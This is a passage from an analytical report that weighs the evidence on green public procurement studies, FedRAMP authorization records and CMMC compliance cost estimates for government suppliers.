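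Emissions data mostly cover big companies, but German researchers have studied smaller ones through a survey of firms' innovations. In *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, Krieger and Zipperer (2022) matched the survey's answers for 2008 and 2014 with a European database of public contracts. They read the award criteria of 4,764 contracts that firms in the survey had won, and counted a contract as green if the criteria mentioned something like emissions, energy use or recycling. Only 242 contracts, won by 94 firms, were green. Most of these had environmental criteria as broad as "environment" or "environmental aspects".

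Krieger and Zipperer compared firms that had won a green contract in the previous three years with other firms. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms that ever won a green contract and firms that never did, and for factors such as firm size, research activity and past patents.

Winning a green contract raised the chance that a firm had introduced a more environmentally friendly product by 20 percentage points. The effect was 25 points for small and medium-sized firms and not significant for larger ones. Smaller winners were also 26 points more likely to name demand as a driver of their environmental innovation. Winning had no significant effect on production processes for firms of any size. Firms could count a product as an innovation even if competitors already sold it, so the result may reflect the spread of existing technology more than invention.

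One contract can be a large part of a small firm's business for the year, which gives a small winner more reason to develop a product that suits the buyer. Fixed costs should make compliance harder for small firms, but the study measures the effect only on those that won, and firms that found the criteria too expensive may never have bid.

The main weakness is that the data don't show whether the contract or the innovation came first. The survey asked about innovations in the previous three years, and the researchers looked for contracts in the same three years. A firm that launched a low-energy pump in the first year and won a green contract with it in the third would look the same in the data as a firm that developed the pump because it had won the contract.

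A newer study, *Identifying Circular Public Procurement with Large Language Models* (Lepers, Krieger and colleagues, 2026), looks further back in time at contracts for "circular" goods and services, such as those designed for reuse, repair or recycling. Contract databases don't label these contracts, so the researchers used a language model to score how closely each of 27,052 contract descriptions resembled scientific abstracts about the circular economy. They then read all 4,935 descriptions that scored above a cutoff and judged 1,742 to be circular.

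In a test sample, 6 percent of the descriptions below the cutoff were also circular. About 22,000 descriptions fell below the cutoff, so at that rate the method missed roughly 1,300 circular contracts, nearly as many as it found. Some firms in the comparison group had therefore probably won circular contracts, which would tend to hide a real effect.

Firms that had won a circular contract three to five years earlier were 10.3 percentage points more likely to report a significant circular innovation, such as a longer-lasting product or a process that uses less material. About 25 percent of firms that had never won one reported such an innovation. Winning public contracts in general made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for firms' other characteristics, which suggests that the circular content of the contracts mattered.

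The delay makes the order of events clearer than in the earlier German study, but the evidence is still thin. Only 329 of the 10,425 yearly observations come from firms that ever won a circular contract. The researchers tested three periods and found no effect for contracts from the most recent three years or from six to eight years earlier. Testing several periods makes a chance finding more likely. The lack of a short-term effect also fits poorly with Krieger and Zipperer, who found an effect within three years, although the two studies define green contracts and innovation differently.

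### Patents and the CO2 Performance Ladder

Ryu and colleagues at Utrecht University studied whether the CO2 Performance Ladder leads firms to innovate. They looked at firms' patents after the firms first won a tender that used the Ladder. In their main comparison, they counted only winners that held a Ladder certificate or obtained one within two years. SKAO, which runs the Ladder, published the study.

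Most Dutch government suppliers don't patent anything. The study reports that only 599 of the 20,223 firms in the procurement data appear in the patent data, although its summary table adds up to 781. Only 181 of the firms with patents had both held a Ladder certificate and won a public tender, so the main result depends on at most 181 firms.

The outcome was a score from 0 to 100 for the technical quality of a firm's patents. After a first Ladder win, certified firms' scores rose by an average of 0.43 points, which was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Within five years on either side of the win, the average increase was 0.28 points, which was significant. Scores vary little, with most firms between 68 and 72, so Ryu and colleagues consider a change of this size meaningful. The study did not measure carbon emissions, and patent scores are not direct evidence of whether emissions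 changed.

Technical quality was also the only patent measure with a robust effect, which the researchers give as one reason for choosing it. The number of patents, their overall quality and their market appeal did not change significantly. Choosing an outcome partly because it showed an effect makes a false positive more likely. If the Ladder had no effect and the four measures were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The researchers also give a theoretical reason for their choice, which is that environmental improvements may take a long time to show up in commercial value.

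The results don't support a firm distinction between certified and uncertified winners of Ladder tenders. The first kind of average was 0.43 points for certified winners and 0.42 for uncertified ones. The second was 0.28 for certified winners and 0.16 for uncertified ones, with margins of error wide enough to cover the difference. Ryu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that certification is what matters, because uncertified winners showed no significant improvement.

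A placebo test, in which the researchers repeated the analysis for tenders that mentioned the environment but did not use the Ladder, has a similar problem. If those tenders had shown no effect, the case that the Ladder itself was the cause would be stronger. But among certified firms, the estimate was 0.23 points, just short of significance and close to the 0.28 for Ladder tenders. The test therefore doesn't show whether the Ladder has any effect beyond that of other green tenders.

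The study's clearest pattern is that firms winning large Ladder contracts improved by about 1 point, while those winning small ones did not improve. As with the US contractors, firms seem to respond more when more money is at stake.

### Green building rules in California cities

These studies all follow the firms that won contracts. The most detailed evidence of a spillover to private buyers comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED. The rules did not apply to private developers.

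The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. The researchers counted private buildings that developers had registered for LEED certification, the first step toward obtaining it. They left out seven cities that had also imposed green rules on private buildings.

Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, and their developers might have built greener without the rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared each adopting city with cities that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, which they used as a sign of green tastes. The four largest cities had no suitable match and were excluded, leaving 26 adopting cities and 180 comparison cities. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which were not used for matching.

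Each year with a green rule was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations in the city, a large effect given that the cities averaged 7.4 over the eight years. The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED accreditation exam rose by about 9 a year, though this estimate was less certain.

The researchers also looked at 80 cities that had no green rule but bordered a city that did. Compared with their own matched cities, these neighbors gained 0.15 more private LEED registrations and 0.7 more accredited professionals a year, increases of roughly 10 percent. The neighbors had not chosen the policy, so their own environmental politics are less likely to explain the increases. Faster building permits for green projects in the adopting city couldn't explain them either. However, the neighbors' governments also registered more LEED buildings, even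 though no rule required it. This could be another spillover, or the whole region may have been turning toward green building.

A stricter analysis compared each city with itself before and after the rule. The increase was still significant in neighboring cities but not in adopting cities, perhaps because there were only 26 of them. Before the rules took effect, private registrations had followed similar paths in both groups, but professionals in the neighboring cities were already getting accredited faster than those in matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate before a rule passes may have encouraged these professionals, but the earlier rise makes it harder to attribute the growth in accreditation to the rule.

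#### Why private developers followed

Simcoe and Toffel considered several explanations for the effect of city rules. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, as it should have been if the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED, because more buyers there would want such buildings. Nor was it stronger in small markets with little competition, where the rules should have had more effect if they mainly helped existing suppliers cut their prices.

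The explanation they favor is that developers hesitate to plan green buildings when few local architects know the LEED standard, and architects have little reason to learn it when few developers want it. A city that commits to LEED for its own buildings gives architects a reason to learn the standard.

For this to work, more accredited professionals must lead to more LEED buildings, and more LEED buildings must lead to more professionals. A correlation can't show that each causes the other, so the researchers used *instrumental variables*, which affect one directly and can affect the other only through the first.

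To test whether more accredited professionals lead to more green buildings, the researchers studied the effects of green rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Such a rule might encourage professionals across the wider area to get accredited, but should otherwise have little effect on local developers. Where distant rules had increased the number of accredited professionals nearby, private LEED registrations were higher too. An increase of about 2.7 times in the number of nearby accredited professionals led to 0.56 more registrations in a city, nearly twice what the simple correlation suggested.

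To test the other direction, whether private LEED registrations increase the number of accredited professionals, they used the amount of new construction, adjusted for a city's population. More construction means more chances that some building will be green. Each additional private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

Both results depend on assumptions that the data can't fully test. For example, if environmental attitudes were changing across a region, distant cities might adopt rules at the same time as local developers turned to LEED, even if the professionals played no part. Simcoe and Toffel also note that a deadlock requires effects in both directions, but that finding those effects doesn't prove a deadlock existed.

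The setting was unusually favorable to LEED adoption. LEED was just becoming the leading standard, and other research had found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more rent, so developers had their own reasons to adopt it. Government was also a major buyer of construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result for mature standards or for markets where the government buys little. They did not measure energy use, and LEED gives points for design features that don't always save energy.

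### A European reform and American factories

A rule can also influence suppliers it does not yet bind. In February 2014 the European Union adopted new procurement directives that encouraged, but did not require, public buyers to consider environmental goals. *The Role of Government Contracting in Corporate Environmental Policies* (Huang, 2025) examines whether the directives changed the behavior of US companies that sold to European governments.

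Huang first checked that European buyers had changed their purchasing, and found that the share of their contract value with green requirements rose by about 5 percentage points from 2014 onward. Huang then compared US firms that had won at least one contract from an EU government buyer by the end of 2013 with US firms that never had. For each toxic chemical, Huang counted the new steps to prevent pollution, such as fixing leaks or changing a production process, that the firms' US plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency.

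Firms with European government customers reported more new steps after the reform than other firms did, and the two groups had not diverged beforehand. Huang estimates the increase at nearly 4 percent, but the size is hard to interpret. The analysis transformed the counts of new steps in a way that lets the estimate be read as a percentage only when the counts are large, and plants reported a new step in only about 7 percent of cases. Relative to the average of the transformed counts, the same estimate would be an increase of about half.

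The EU also passed a law in 2014 requiring many companies to report on their environmental and social performance, and European companies might have pressed their American suppliers to improve their environmental practices. When Huang included government and corporate customers in the same analysis, the effect of government customers remained and that of corporate customers was no longer significant. The timing is less convincing, because the increase began in 2014 but EU countries had until April 2016 to write the procurement directives into national law. Some firms may have acted early, or something else that year may have affected companies with business in Europe.

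If the effect is real, it differs from the effect of winning a green contract. The firms Huang studied had a customer whose preferences were changing, and some may have cut pollution to compete for contracts they then lost, which the participation rule allows for. But the data are counts of steps that plants reported, and Huang chose not to study whether toxic emissions fell.

### Where the studies agree and what they leave out

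All of these studies find some improvement among the firms or cities that green purchasing reached. In the US and Dutch data, the improvement was larger where firms had more green revenue or bigger contracts. The reductions in emissions and the circular innovations took at least two years to appear, perhaps because firms needed time to develop products or replace equipment. A government that judged a new requirement after one year could easily miss its effects.

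The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Krieger worked on both German papers, which use the same survey, and Titl worked on both the Dutch study and the newer version of the US one. Most of the main estimates are only just statistically significant, and several appear alongside null results on other measures.

These studies leave out many ordinary suppliers. The US emissions results cover only listed companies that disclose emissions, and the Dutch results cover only firms with patents, which excludes most of the builders the Ladder was designed for. The German survey includes firms with as few as five employees, but very few of them had won green contracts. A small, unlisted manufacturer that sells most of its output to the government might respond much more strongly than a multinational, or might be unable to afford the change.

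Dutch procurement records also name only the winning bidders, so Ryu and colleagues used certified firms that had never won a tender as a rough substitute for the losing ones. A firm that improved its products but lost its bid would be counted in the unaffected comparison group, making the policy look less effective. If a firm gave up on government work, the study would not count that as a drawback of the policy.

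Without data on losing bidders, it is also hard to tell what happened to total emissions. If a winner cuts its emissions per dollar of assets by 5 percent but its assets grow by 10 percent, its own emissions rise by 4.5 percent. Total emissions could still fall if it took business from a much dirtier rival, a possibility that Chiappinelli and colleagues raise but can't test. They could rise if the rival was just as clean or found other customers. To settle this, researchers would need records of every bid, so that they could compare how emissions changed at firms that narrowly won and firms that narrowly lost.

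## What FedRAMP's records show about cloud suppliers

The evidence on cloud security comes mostly from FedRAMP's own counts of the services it has authorized and from GAO audits of how agencies used those services. These records have no comparison group of companies that stayed out of the program, so they can't isolate its effect the way the green procurement studies try to. But they cover suppliers of every size and show when suppliers sought authorization and what delayed them.

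### Authorizations and reuse

FedRAMP became operational in June 2012. By April 2023 it had 300 authorized services and another 92 in the pipeline, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). That is fewer than 30 authorizations a year. The pace was higher toward the end of that period, but FedRAMP (2025) put its average for the five years to mid-2024 at under 50 a year. It made 49 authorizations in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*. In fiscal 2025, it completed 144.

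| Date | Authorized services | Authorizations by the 24 major agencies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | – | 390 |
| July 2019 | – | 926 |
| April 2023 | 300 | 1,478 |
| July 2024 | Just under 350 | – |
| July 2026 | About 662 | – |

The right-hand column counts each agency's decision to use a service, so one service can appear many times. The figures for 2017 and 2019 come from GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). In 2023, each service had about five agencies on average (1,478 divided by 300), including the sponsor. Six agencies had 100 or more authorizations, and thirteen had fewer than 50.

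Reuse makes FedRAMP more attractive under the participation rule because each additional agency adds to a supplier's covered sales without another full assessment. A company that expects five agency customers can justify a much higher fixed cost than one that expects only its sponsor. But the average comes from services that finished the process, and a company deciding whether to start can't know how many agencies will follow the first.

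By GAO's count, the number of agency authorizations grew by about 260 a year between 2017 and 2019, then by about 150 a year until 2023. FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new reuse authorizations in fiscal 2025, which would mean growth had sped up sharply if both counts covered the same agencies. Outsiders can no longer follow the trend, because FedRAMP removed reuse figures from its public marketplace in July 2026.

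### The search for a sponsor

Reuse also gives agencies a reason not to sponsor anyone. The sponsor pays for staff to review the supplier's documents and guide it through the process. Later agencies can rely on most of that work, so each agency does better if another goes first. Suppliers told GAO that agencies had said they wanted to use a service but didn't want the expense of sponsoring it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group that FedRAMP quotes, wrote in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

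GAO sent questionnaires to 13 suppliers and six agencies. Four suppliers, two of them small businesses, said it was hard to find a sponsor. Five agencies said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service. These numbers probably understate the problem, because GAO chose only suppliers whose services were already authorized, which excluded companies that never found a sponsor.

Suppliers could once go through the Joint Authorization Board instead of finding an agency sponsor. The board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), reviewed a limited number of services and favored those that agencies already used. It stopped this work before fiscal 2025 began. When FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025, it told new suppliers in its press kit that agency sponsorship was the only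 available route. GSA published advice to its administrator that called the limited number of paths "a major barrier to entry."

### Agencies that bought without authorization

A purchase condition works only if buyers enforce it. OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014, except private clouds run entirely inside federal facilities. In a GAO survey sent out in June 2018, 15 of the 24 major agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP. One used 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Of the 47 suppliers that answered GAO's survey, 31 said agencies had used their unauthorized services during fiscal 2017.

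Agencies' use of unauthorized cloud services had become less common by early fiscal 2023, when nine agencies reported to OMB that they were using such services and 14 reported that they were not. One of the nine was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The Defense Department reported separately.

Even nine may be too low, because the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, but neither was among the nine. The two departments may have stopped by the time they reported to OMB, or their reports may have been incomplete. They said that some services met specific needs and that others were in use before FedRAMP existed. GAO partly blamed OMB for not adequately monitoring whether agencies followed the rule.

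If suppliers can sell to agencies without FedRAMP authorization, the requirement works partly as an award criterion, which gives them less incentive to get authorized. That incentive is weakest for a supplier whose main customer is an agency that overlooks the rule.

Agencies can also relax the timing of certification. Edwards (2026) reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that the VA clarified in July 2026 that a cloud company does not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a contract. Under the participation rule, letting companies prove compliance after the award makes complying worthwhile for more of them.

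### What suppliers built

A company whose commercial product doesn't meet the federal rules can upgrade it for all customers, build a separate edition for government, or put its software on a platform that already has FedRAMP authorization. Only the upgrade directly benefits private customers. A company that builds a government edition may make that edition much more secure without changing its commercial product.

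FedRAMP's records suggest that suppliers usually chose to offer government editions of their services. FedRAMP wrote that "nearly every service" it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused offering. It did not publish a count or explain how it classified the services, and it made the claim while arguing that the old process should be replaced. GAO's interviews provide similar but more limited evidence. Four of the 13 suppliers interviewed complained that they had to duplicate functions, such as vulnerability management, in their commercial and federal environments.

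FedRAMP also called the government editions less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones. It gave no measurements, but the old rules could make new features reach agencies later than commercial customers, because a supplier needed approval before making a significant change to an authorized service. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, estimated in 2023 that approval took 4 to 12 months.

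A slow approval process can also delay security improvements. OMB's 2024 guidance told FedRAMP to let suppliers "deploy changes and fixes at their own pace," without advance approval for each one. FedRAMP then began testing whether Rev5 suppliers could notify agencies of significant changes instead of requesting permission. If the approval rule caused the lag, the government editions of suppliers that switch to notification should catch up.

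FedRAMP's counts don't show whether government editions are less secure than commercial ones, because they don't include side-by-side tests of the two. An outside assessor has tested the government edition against hundreds of controls, and it may have stronger encryption or tighter access than the commercial edition, but it may also receive fixes later.

Hosting on an authorized platform is a newer business. Knox Systems, for example, runs an authorized cloud environment in which other companies can install their software. FedRAMP (2025) published a description of the platform as a way to streamline authorization for software suppliers. *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Vannevar obtained authorization at the high level for its AI-based homeland security software through a partnership with Knox.

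With this arrangement, the platform operator handles some of the safeguards. The government gets a protected service, but the software company may change little about how it works outside that environment. No one has published a total for such arrangements. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has listed the outside resources each service relies on and how it uses them, so a researcher could now try to count these arrangements. Many cloud services rent servers from a larger company, so the researcher would need to separate ordinary hosting from platforms that take on much of the compliance work.

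Upgrades to the commercial product are the hardest to count. Eight of GAO's 13 suppliers, including three small businesses, said changing their services to meet the requirements was costly and slow. Several had built for commercial customers and had to re-engineer their infrastructure, and two had to change how they encrypted data. GAO did not report whether commercial customers received the improvements.

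These answers are still the best evidence in the records against a pure selection effect, because a company that already met the standard would have had little to rebuild. Suppliers might exaggerate the burden in the hope of lighter rules, but officials at four of the six agencies also said that suppliers were not always fully prepared when they first applied. Some of the problems were with suppliers' documents and their understanding of the process, though, and not all of the re-engineering necessarily made the services safer.

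### Testing the 2025 increase

In August 2025, GSA announced that FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations so far that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, and another four through the first 20x pilot. GSA said authorization now took about five weeks instead of more than a year, and credited the improvement to a modernization effort centered on 20x.

Most of the increase in FedRAMP authorizations came through the old route rather than 20x. Only 4 of the 118 authorizations came through 20x. Over the full fiscal year, 20x produced 13 of the 144 authorizations, and the old route produced the other 131. The total rose by 95 from the year before, and the old route accounted for 82 of that increase.

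The timing points to a simpler cause, FedRAMP's effort to clear its backlog. When fiscal 2025 began, nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP's final review, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 authorizations that year. By December 2024 it had made the backlog its top priority, and it moved nearly all its staff to that work. GSA announced 20x the following March. More than 100 of the 118 authorizations came in the six months to late July, but the first four from 20x came only in July.

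If all of the nearly 90 waiting services received authorization that year, they made up about two-thirds of the old route's total. The other 40 or so would be close to the number authorized in an ordinary year.

The fall in review time is largely the same event measured differently. In a steady queue, the average wait is roughly the number of services waiting divided by the number completed in a given period:

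wait = services in queue / services completed per period

With 90 services in the queue and 50 completed a year, the wait is 1.8 years. That fits FedRAMP's account that final reviews took more than a year and sometimes almost two. By July 2025 the queue was under 15, and the old route had been completing about 2.6 services a week. At that rate, 15 services would take a little under six weeks, so the short wait was an almost automatic result of clearing the queue.

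The five weeks also cover only FedRAMP's final review. FedRAMP estimated that a new supplier needed two to three years for the whole process, which includes rebuilding the product, passing an outside assessment and getting an agency to sign. The final review became shorter by up to a year or more, but a company starting in 2025 still had most of the earlier work ahead of it.

FedRAMP's board also allowed reviewers to focus the final review on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. Some of the speed therefore came from a narrower review. Whether security suffered depends on what the old review was catching. Coalfire, an assessment firm, said in *RAMPCon 2025 Redefining FedRAMP for the Future* that most comments from FedRAMP's staff had concerned documentation and not technical safeguards. If that is right, agencies lost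 little, but Coalfire earns money from suppliers in the program and has an interest in making it faster.

#### Signs of new interest among suppliers

Authorizations depend on how fast FedRAMP works, so the number of packages that suppliers submit is a better measure of their response. FedRAMP received 69 packages for the old route by the end of July 2025, more than the previous full-year record of 67 in fiscal 2023. At that pace, the fiscal year's total would be about 83, a quarter above the record. Authorizations nearly tripled over the previous year, so submissions grew much more slowly than authorizations.

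Most of the companies behind those 69 packages had probably decided to apply before 20x existed, given how long the process takes. Readiness reports, which come from an optional early check by an outside assessor, are a more current sign of interest. Suppliers had submitted 45 by July, compared with a previous full-year record of 31. Faster reviews or growing federal demand for cloud software could have encouraged some of them.

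The increase continued after the backlog was gone, so clearing it can't explain the later growth. Slightly more than 350 services had completed FedRAMP before fiscal 2025, and the year's 144 would bring the total to roughly 500. By July 2026 there were about 662. If FedRAMP counted services the same way each time, it added about 160 in under ten months, a faster pace than in fiscal 2025. Many of these suppliers would also have started before 20x, but the shorter final review may have kept some from giving up.

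### Results of the 20x pilots

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete applications to the first 20x pilot, which accepted them from May 30 to August 18, 2025. FedRAMP had reviewed only 13 by the end of September because more companies applied than it had expected. A government shutdown then prevented it from meeting with suppliers until mid-November. Automated evidence had reduced the paperwork, but suppliers using the new route still had to wait for reviews.

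FedRAMP reports an initial 12 authorizations from those 26 applications, and its year-end review gives 13. By either count, nearly every company whose review was complete had passed. This could mean that the new method suited suppliers, that the best-prepared companies had volunteered, or that the bar was low. The pilot's results don't show which explanation is right. Its authorizations covered only low-impact services and lasted 12 months, so they are not equivalent to an ordinary Rev5 authorization.

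The pilot offered a rough test of the sponsor bottleneck, because applicants did not need a sponsor. In under three months, it drew more than a third as many applications as the old route received in ten. The largest group came from makers of governance, risk and compliance software, which companies use to manage their own audits. FedRAMP concluded that removing the sponsor requirement had made it possible for such products to seek authorization. But the pilot also required less documentation, and compliance software makers had an unusual reason to join, since an early 20x authorization would advertise their products.

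The second pilot, at the moderate level, drew 14 qualifying applications and produced an initial eight authorizations by the end of March 2026. FedRAMP had limited its first group to three participants and chosen who could apply, so the small total is weak evidence about demand.

FedRAMP opened 20x to the public that summer. It began accepting marketplace listings under the new rules in July and received nearly 30 listing forms within 30 days, according to FedRAMP (2026). By early November, Will counted seven entry-level Class A certifications, 12 pilot certifications in Class B and 14 in Class C. Perplexity's full Class C certification brings the total to 34, equal to about 5 percent of the number of services FedRAMP had certified as of July.

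Under the new route, some government products are still separate from commercial ones. Its certified services include OpenAI's ChatGPT, but also Google Gemini for Government. FedRAMP says agencies already widely use the products certified in the pilot, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this.

Almost all certified services still hold Rev5 certifications, so the larger test will be whether their suppliers move to 20x or leave. On December 1, 2026, FedRAMP announced initiatives to close out the remaining Rev5 certifications.

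### From throughput to security

All of these figures measure how many services passed, how quickly they passed, or how many agencies used them. None is a breach rate, so they can't show whether authorized services suffer fewer break-ins. The nearest substitute is opinion from GAO's 2019 audit, in which almost half of the 24 agencies said that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data.

In 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact suppliers about a government emergency directive on cybersecurity, but many messages never arrived because suppliers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP then made a working security contact a condition of certification and began testing these contacts every quarter. In the first test with immediate penalties, held in July 2026, 652 services responded and 10 did not (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP publicly named the ten, which included products from Accenture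 Federal Services and CGI Federal, and threatened to revoke their certifications.

The test covers one simple duty, suppliers knew that tests would come every quarter, and some responded late. Still, it checked conduct directly instead of relying on a document, and almost every supplier passed once it could lose its certification for failing.

Security also depends on the customer. An agency can misconfigure a well-protected service or fail to notice an intruder using a valid account. In 2019, GAO found that all four agencies it examined closely had incomplete plans for fixing known weaknesses in systems that used authorized cloud services. In June 2026, it recommended that the State Department, the VA and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal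 Cloud Security Practices*).

A study of breaches would need to account for these differences between customers. Researchers could, for example, compare the commercial and government editions sold by the same company, which share much of their software. They could measure how often intruders get into each edition and how long the company takes to fix the same flaw in both. They would have to adjust for government data attracting more determined attackers, and they would need incident records that companies rarely publish.

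## Estimates of what compliance costs a supplier

Published estimates of what a single certificate costs differ several-fold. The Pentagon estimates a cost of about $102,000 for a small company that needs an outside assessment at CMMC Level 2. The Small Business Administration says the total can reach $593,800.

Such a company pays to meet the standard, to prepare evidence that it does, and to be assessed. Meeting the standard may require new login tools, encryption, a separate network and people to run them. Preparing evidence involves writing a security plan and collecting records showing that each safeguard works. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same distinction and warns that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

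### The Pentagon's cost tables

The Pentagon built its estimate from hours and hourly rates, which it published in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the program's final rule. These are its Level 2 figures for one company:

| Item | Small firm, self-assessment | Small firm, outside assessment | Larger firm, outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
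| Planning and preparing | $14,426 | $20,699 | $26,264 |
| Company's work during the assessment | $15,542 | $45,509 | $28,600 |
| Reporting results and first affirmation | $4,310 | $4,310 | $5,424 |
| Assessor's fee | None | $31,234 | $52,056 |
| Total | $34,277 | $101,752 | $112,345 |

The assessor's fee is less than a third of the small firm's total. It is based on a three-person team working a total of 120 hours at about $260 an hour. Of the other $70,500, about $46,000 goes to an outside IT provider, and most of the rest pays for 126 hours of a director's time.

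Moving from self-assessment to an outside assessment adds about $67,500, more than twice the assessor's fee. The department expected a small firm to spend far more time preparing for and working with an outside team than checking itself.

The small firm also spends more on its own part of the assessment, at $70,500 compared with $60,300 for the larger firm. The department assumed that small firms would hire specialists at $260 an hour, while larger firms would mostly use their own IT staff at $36 to $97 an hour. In total, a small firm pays about 91 percent as much as a larger one, so the cost is close to the fixed cost that puts small firms at a disadvantage in the economic models.

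These figures exclude the cost of implementing and maintaining the 110 requirements and fixing any gaps, and are based on the company passing on its first attempt. GAO quotes a range of $4,042 to $117,768 from the same estimates, which also excludes spending on security itself. Both ends of the range are for larger firms. The low figure covers a yearly Level 1 self-assessment, and the high figure covers a Level 2 certification with three years of affirmations.

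The assessor's fee could also be higher than the department assumed. The department expected outside firms to assess 4,452 medium and large companies in the program's fourth year. At 200 hours each, that is about 890,000 hours of work. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, so each would have to work about 1,400 hours on those companies before assessing any small ones. Unless many more people qualified, assessors could charge more. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argues in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) that a shortage is already driving up the price.

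The department counted the cost of meeting the standard only at Level 3, because the 24 extra requirements were new. It estimated that a larger firm would spend $21.1 million at the start and $4.12 million a year after that to meet them, compared with $39,021 for the Level 3 assessment. The difference shows how much a cost estimate can depend on whether it includes the security work, though the ratio doesn't apply to an ordinary Level 2 supplier, because Level 3 firms defend against foreign intelligence services.

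### The SBA's higher totals

In a July 2026 news release welcoming the suspension of the program's second phase, the SBA gave upper figures for total compliance costs rather than averages. It said these costs "can reach" about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself (SBA, 2026).

The release attributes the numbers to "SBA analysis" but doesn't explain the method. It doesn't list the cost items, describe a sample of firms or give the period over which a firm would spend the money. Since the SBA calls the numbers total costs, they presumably include the cost of meeting the standard, which would explain much of the difference from the Pentagon's figures.

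The cost of meeting the security requirements probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the SBA's and the Pentagon's estimates. The SBA's totals for the two Level 2 assessment routes are $205,200 apart, while the Pentagon's differ by only $67,500. A firm has to meet the same 110 requirements on either route, so meeting them should add about the same amount to both totals. The SBA may have assumed higher assessor fees, more preparation, or a different kind of firm for each route.

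Overwatch Tools' *Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (2026) attributes the self-assessment total mainly to wasted effort, such as securing computers that never handle government data and rewriting inadequate documents. Overwatch Tools presents this explanation as its own analysis, not the SBA's, and sells a $2,495-a-year package meant to prevent that waste.

Invoices and staff records from certified firms would be a better check on both agencies' estimates. In 2025 the SBA's Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms within the government, told the Pentagon that its cost estimate was too low. The office invited firms to a March 2026 meeting to report what certification had cost them (SBA Office of Advocacy, *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Small Business Impacts*, 2026). The SBA didn't say in its release whether its totals draw on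 those reports.

### Whether to count duties owed since 2017

The Pentagon left the cost of meeting the standard out of its estimate because contractors that handle CUI had to implement the 110 requirements by the end of 2017. Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026), an opinion article, makes the same point. On this view, a contractor that first spends $250,000 on security in 2026 is paying for work it should have done years earlier. It may also have won earlier contracts by underbidding competitors that complied on time.

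However, a firm deciding whether to stay in the defense market has to pay the full cost of compliance, no matter when the requirement took effect. If nobody checked before and an assessor is about to, the firm spends the money because of the program. An economist measuring CMMC's effect would compare the firm's spending with and without the program, and so would count the $250,000.

If the department claims the security gains from contractors that had not been meeting the requirements, it also has to count what those contractors spend to comply. Most of any gain would come from them, so leaving out their spending would make the program look better than it is.

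For some firms, compliance is a new cost rather than an overdue one. A company bidding for its first defense contract was never subject to the older requirements. Neither was a subcontractor that doesn't handle CUI, but CSIS reports that main contractors increasingly require Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently need it. The main contractors ask for the higher level as a precaution because they aren't sure whether they will have to share CUI later.

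No single figure for the cost of CMMC fits every contractor, because the cost depends on whether a contractor already had to meet the standard and whether it did. Suppose meeting the standard costs $250,000 and proving it costs $105,000. A contractor that has complied since 2017 pays $105,000 because of CMMC, on top of the upkeep it already owed. One that ignored the rules pays $355,000, but it should have spent $250,000 of that already. A newcomer also pays $355,000, but had no earlier obligation to meet the standard.

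### How much government work covers the cost

The revenue a firm needs to break even is its compliance cost divided by its profit margin:

covered revenue needed = compliance cost / profit margin

At the 8 percent margin used earlier, a small firm would need these amounts over a certificate's three-year life. The Pentagon's figures here include the two later annual affirmations.

| Estimate | Cost | Covered revenue needed over three years |
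|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, self-assessment | $37,196 | $0.5 million |
| Pentagon, outside assessment | $104,670 | $1.3 million |
| SBA, self-assessment | Up to $388,600 | Up to $4.9 million |
| SBA, outside assessment | Up to $593,800 | Up to $7.4 million |

A machine shop with $500,000 a year in covered sales would earn $120,000 on them over three years. It would keep about $15,000 of that after an outside assessment at the Pentagon's estimated cost. At the SBA's upper estimate, it would lose more than $470,000. This calculation shows when a firm would be financially better off leaving the defense market, but it doesn't measure how many firms left.

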